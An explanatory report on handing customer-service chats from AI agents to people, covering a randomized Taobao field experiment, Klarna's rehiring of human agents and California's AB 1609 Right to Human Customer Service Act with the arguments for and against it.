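### A field experiment at Taobao

The most detailed field evidence on handover comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site in China. In August 2024, the company randomly gave 302 customer service workers an AI agent to supervise, while 345 others worked without one. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 680,676 chats from that month. The agent was allowed to handle only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats, and a worker could take over any of its chats. A monitoring program also checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities and for signs of frustration.

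On these standard requests, the agent shortened chats by about 15% but lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within a week didn't change significantly in the main analysis, though it rose when chats were grouped by hour instead of by day.

The results depended on how the chat reached a person. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar ones that workers handled from start to finish.

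| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

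Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which gives 64.6% instead of 48% in the last row. The fall in repeat contacts after workers stepped in could be due to chance.

Customers gave low ratings to the chats that the agent finished alone, but they were no more likely to come back with the same issue. Wang and colleagues attribute the ratings to the way the agent communicated. An operator would need both measures to see that customers disliked the agent even though it seemed to be solving their problems. Customers rated only about 17% of all chats.

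Handovers prompted by frustration went worst. They tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over showed less initiative and wrote fewer messages than after technical handovers (8.9 on average, compared with 10.0). Wang and colleagues think workers put in less effort when they think a conversation can't be saved. If so, the employee's chance of error in the threshold formula rises while the agent keeps trying, and a late transfer may no longer be worthwhile.

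Part of this gap may come from differences between the customers, because Alibaba randomized the workers but not the reasons for handover. The chats used for comparison probably included many calm customers, and some of the frustrated customers might have given a person a low rating too.

The agent slightly improved the workers' other chats. Workers who supervised it switched away from those chats less often, finished them about 2% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster with no significant change in quality.

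Alibaba could instead have assigned all supervision to specialists, who might notice customers' frustration sooner. But Wang and colleagues warn that specialists would deal mostly with customers the agent had already failed, which could exhaust them, and that they might lose touch with ordinary service work.

The agent dates from 2024 and needed a person in 65% of its chats. A current agent would probably handle more of them without help, but better software doesn't by itself make employees more willing to help an angry customer.

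### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known company to change its mind about customer service without people. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

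In *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, Chum (2026) draws the lesson that complicated cases need experts. Klarna's figure of 700 was an estimate of the assistant's workload, although the article's headline presents it as the number of workers dismissed.

Klarna continued to develop AI assistants, and in November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a new one on WhatsApp and iMessage. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), the assistant finds and buys products for the customer and handles returns and restaurant bookings. Klarna's return to human agents was a management decision with no control group, so it is much weaker evidence of what people add than the Taobao experiment is.

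### California's 15-minute rule

From January 1, 2027, California will require large companies to let customers speak to a person. The governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on September 28, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the act covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California.

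During regular business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a person wherever they offer customer service. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Businesses covered by a particular state pharmacy rule can instead call back within one business hour. After the customer reaches a person, the business must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour. It must not present a chatbot as human.

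The act has broad exceptions. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a business doesn't have to open a phone line or any other channel it didn't already offer. The act doesn't cover services, or parts of services, that have a free version. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines only for other businesses, and telecom and water services that comply with certain state rules. A business isn't at fault if an outage, an emergency or something else beyond its control prevents it from complying.

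A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can sue, so a customer who waits for an hour can complain but can't claim damages under the act. A business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply with the act.

#### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bill argued that bad automated service can do serious harm. The office of its author, Assemblymember Zbur (2026), pointed to delays that affect people's medications, travel and utility accounts. A California Assembly committee analysis described customers stuck in "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. A union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill, and Zbur also told GovTech that it would be good for the workforce.

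The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The survey doesn't show that human agents would have solved the customers' problems more often.

Businesses objected most to the deadlines. Zbur originally wanted a limit of five minutes, and lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, according to GovTech. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute version too rigid and said it had enforcement gaps. By June the limit was 15 minutes, but CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, still argued that it would rush employees, make it harder to put urgent cases first and force companies to staff for their busiest hours. The trade group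 Internet Works warned that companies might drop helpful chatbots and offer only static help pages.

The final text makes some of the changes CalChamber had asked for. It names outages and power shutoffs as valid excuses and uses the account address to decide who counts as Californian. The appointment option also lets companies avoid staffing for every peak. But it weakens the protection for customers with urgent problems, such as a traveler who needs a hotel room tonight and is offered a call tomorrow afternoon.

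CalChamber also wanted the duty to apply only after the chatbot had failed to help. An earlier California law on food delivery works that way, requiring platforms to connect customers to a person if automation can't address the issue, according to Customer Experience Dive. AB 1609 has no such condition, so a company must offer a person even when its agent would be quicker and more accurate. Some transfers will be unnecessary, but customers can reach a person even when an overconfident agent would have continued handling the request.

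PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Zendesk's pricing change makes each transfer cheaper for the operator, but it also gives Zendesk a financial reason to want its agent to finish more conversations alone.

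CalChamber had asked whether any live representative would be enough, or whether the customer had to reach someone able to solve the problem. The final text requires a person who provides customer service, but that person doesn't need the right skills or authority. The business also doesn't have to pass on the conversation, so a customer who reaches someone in ten minutes may still have to explain everything again.
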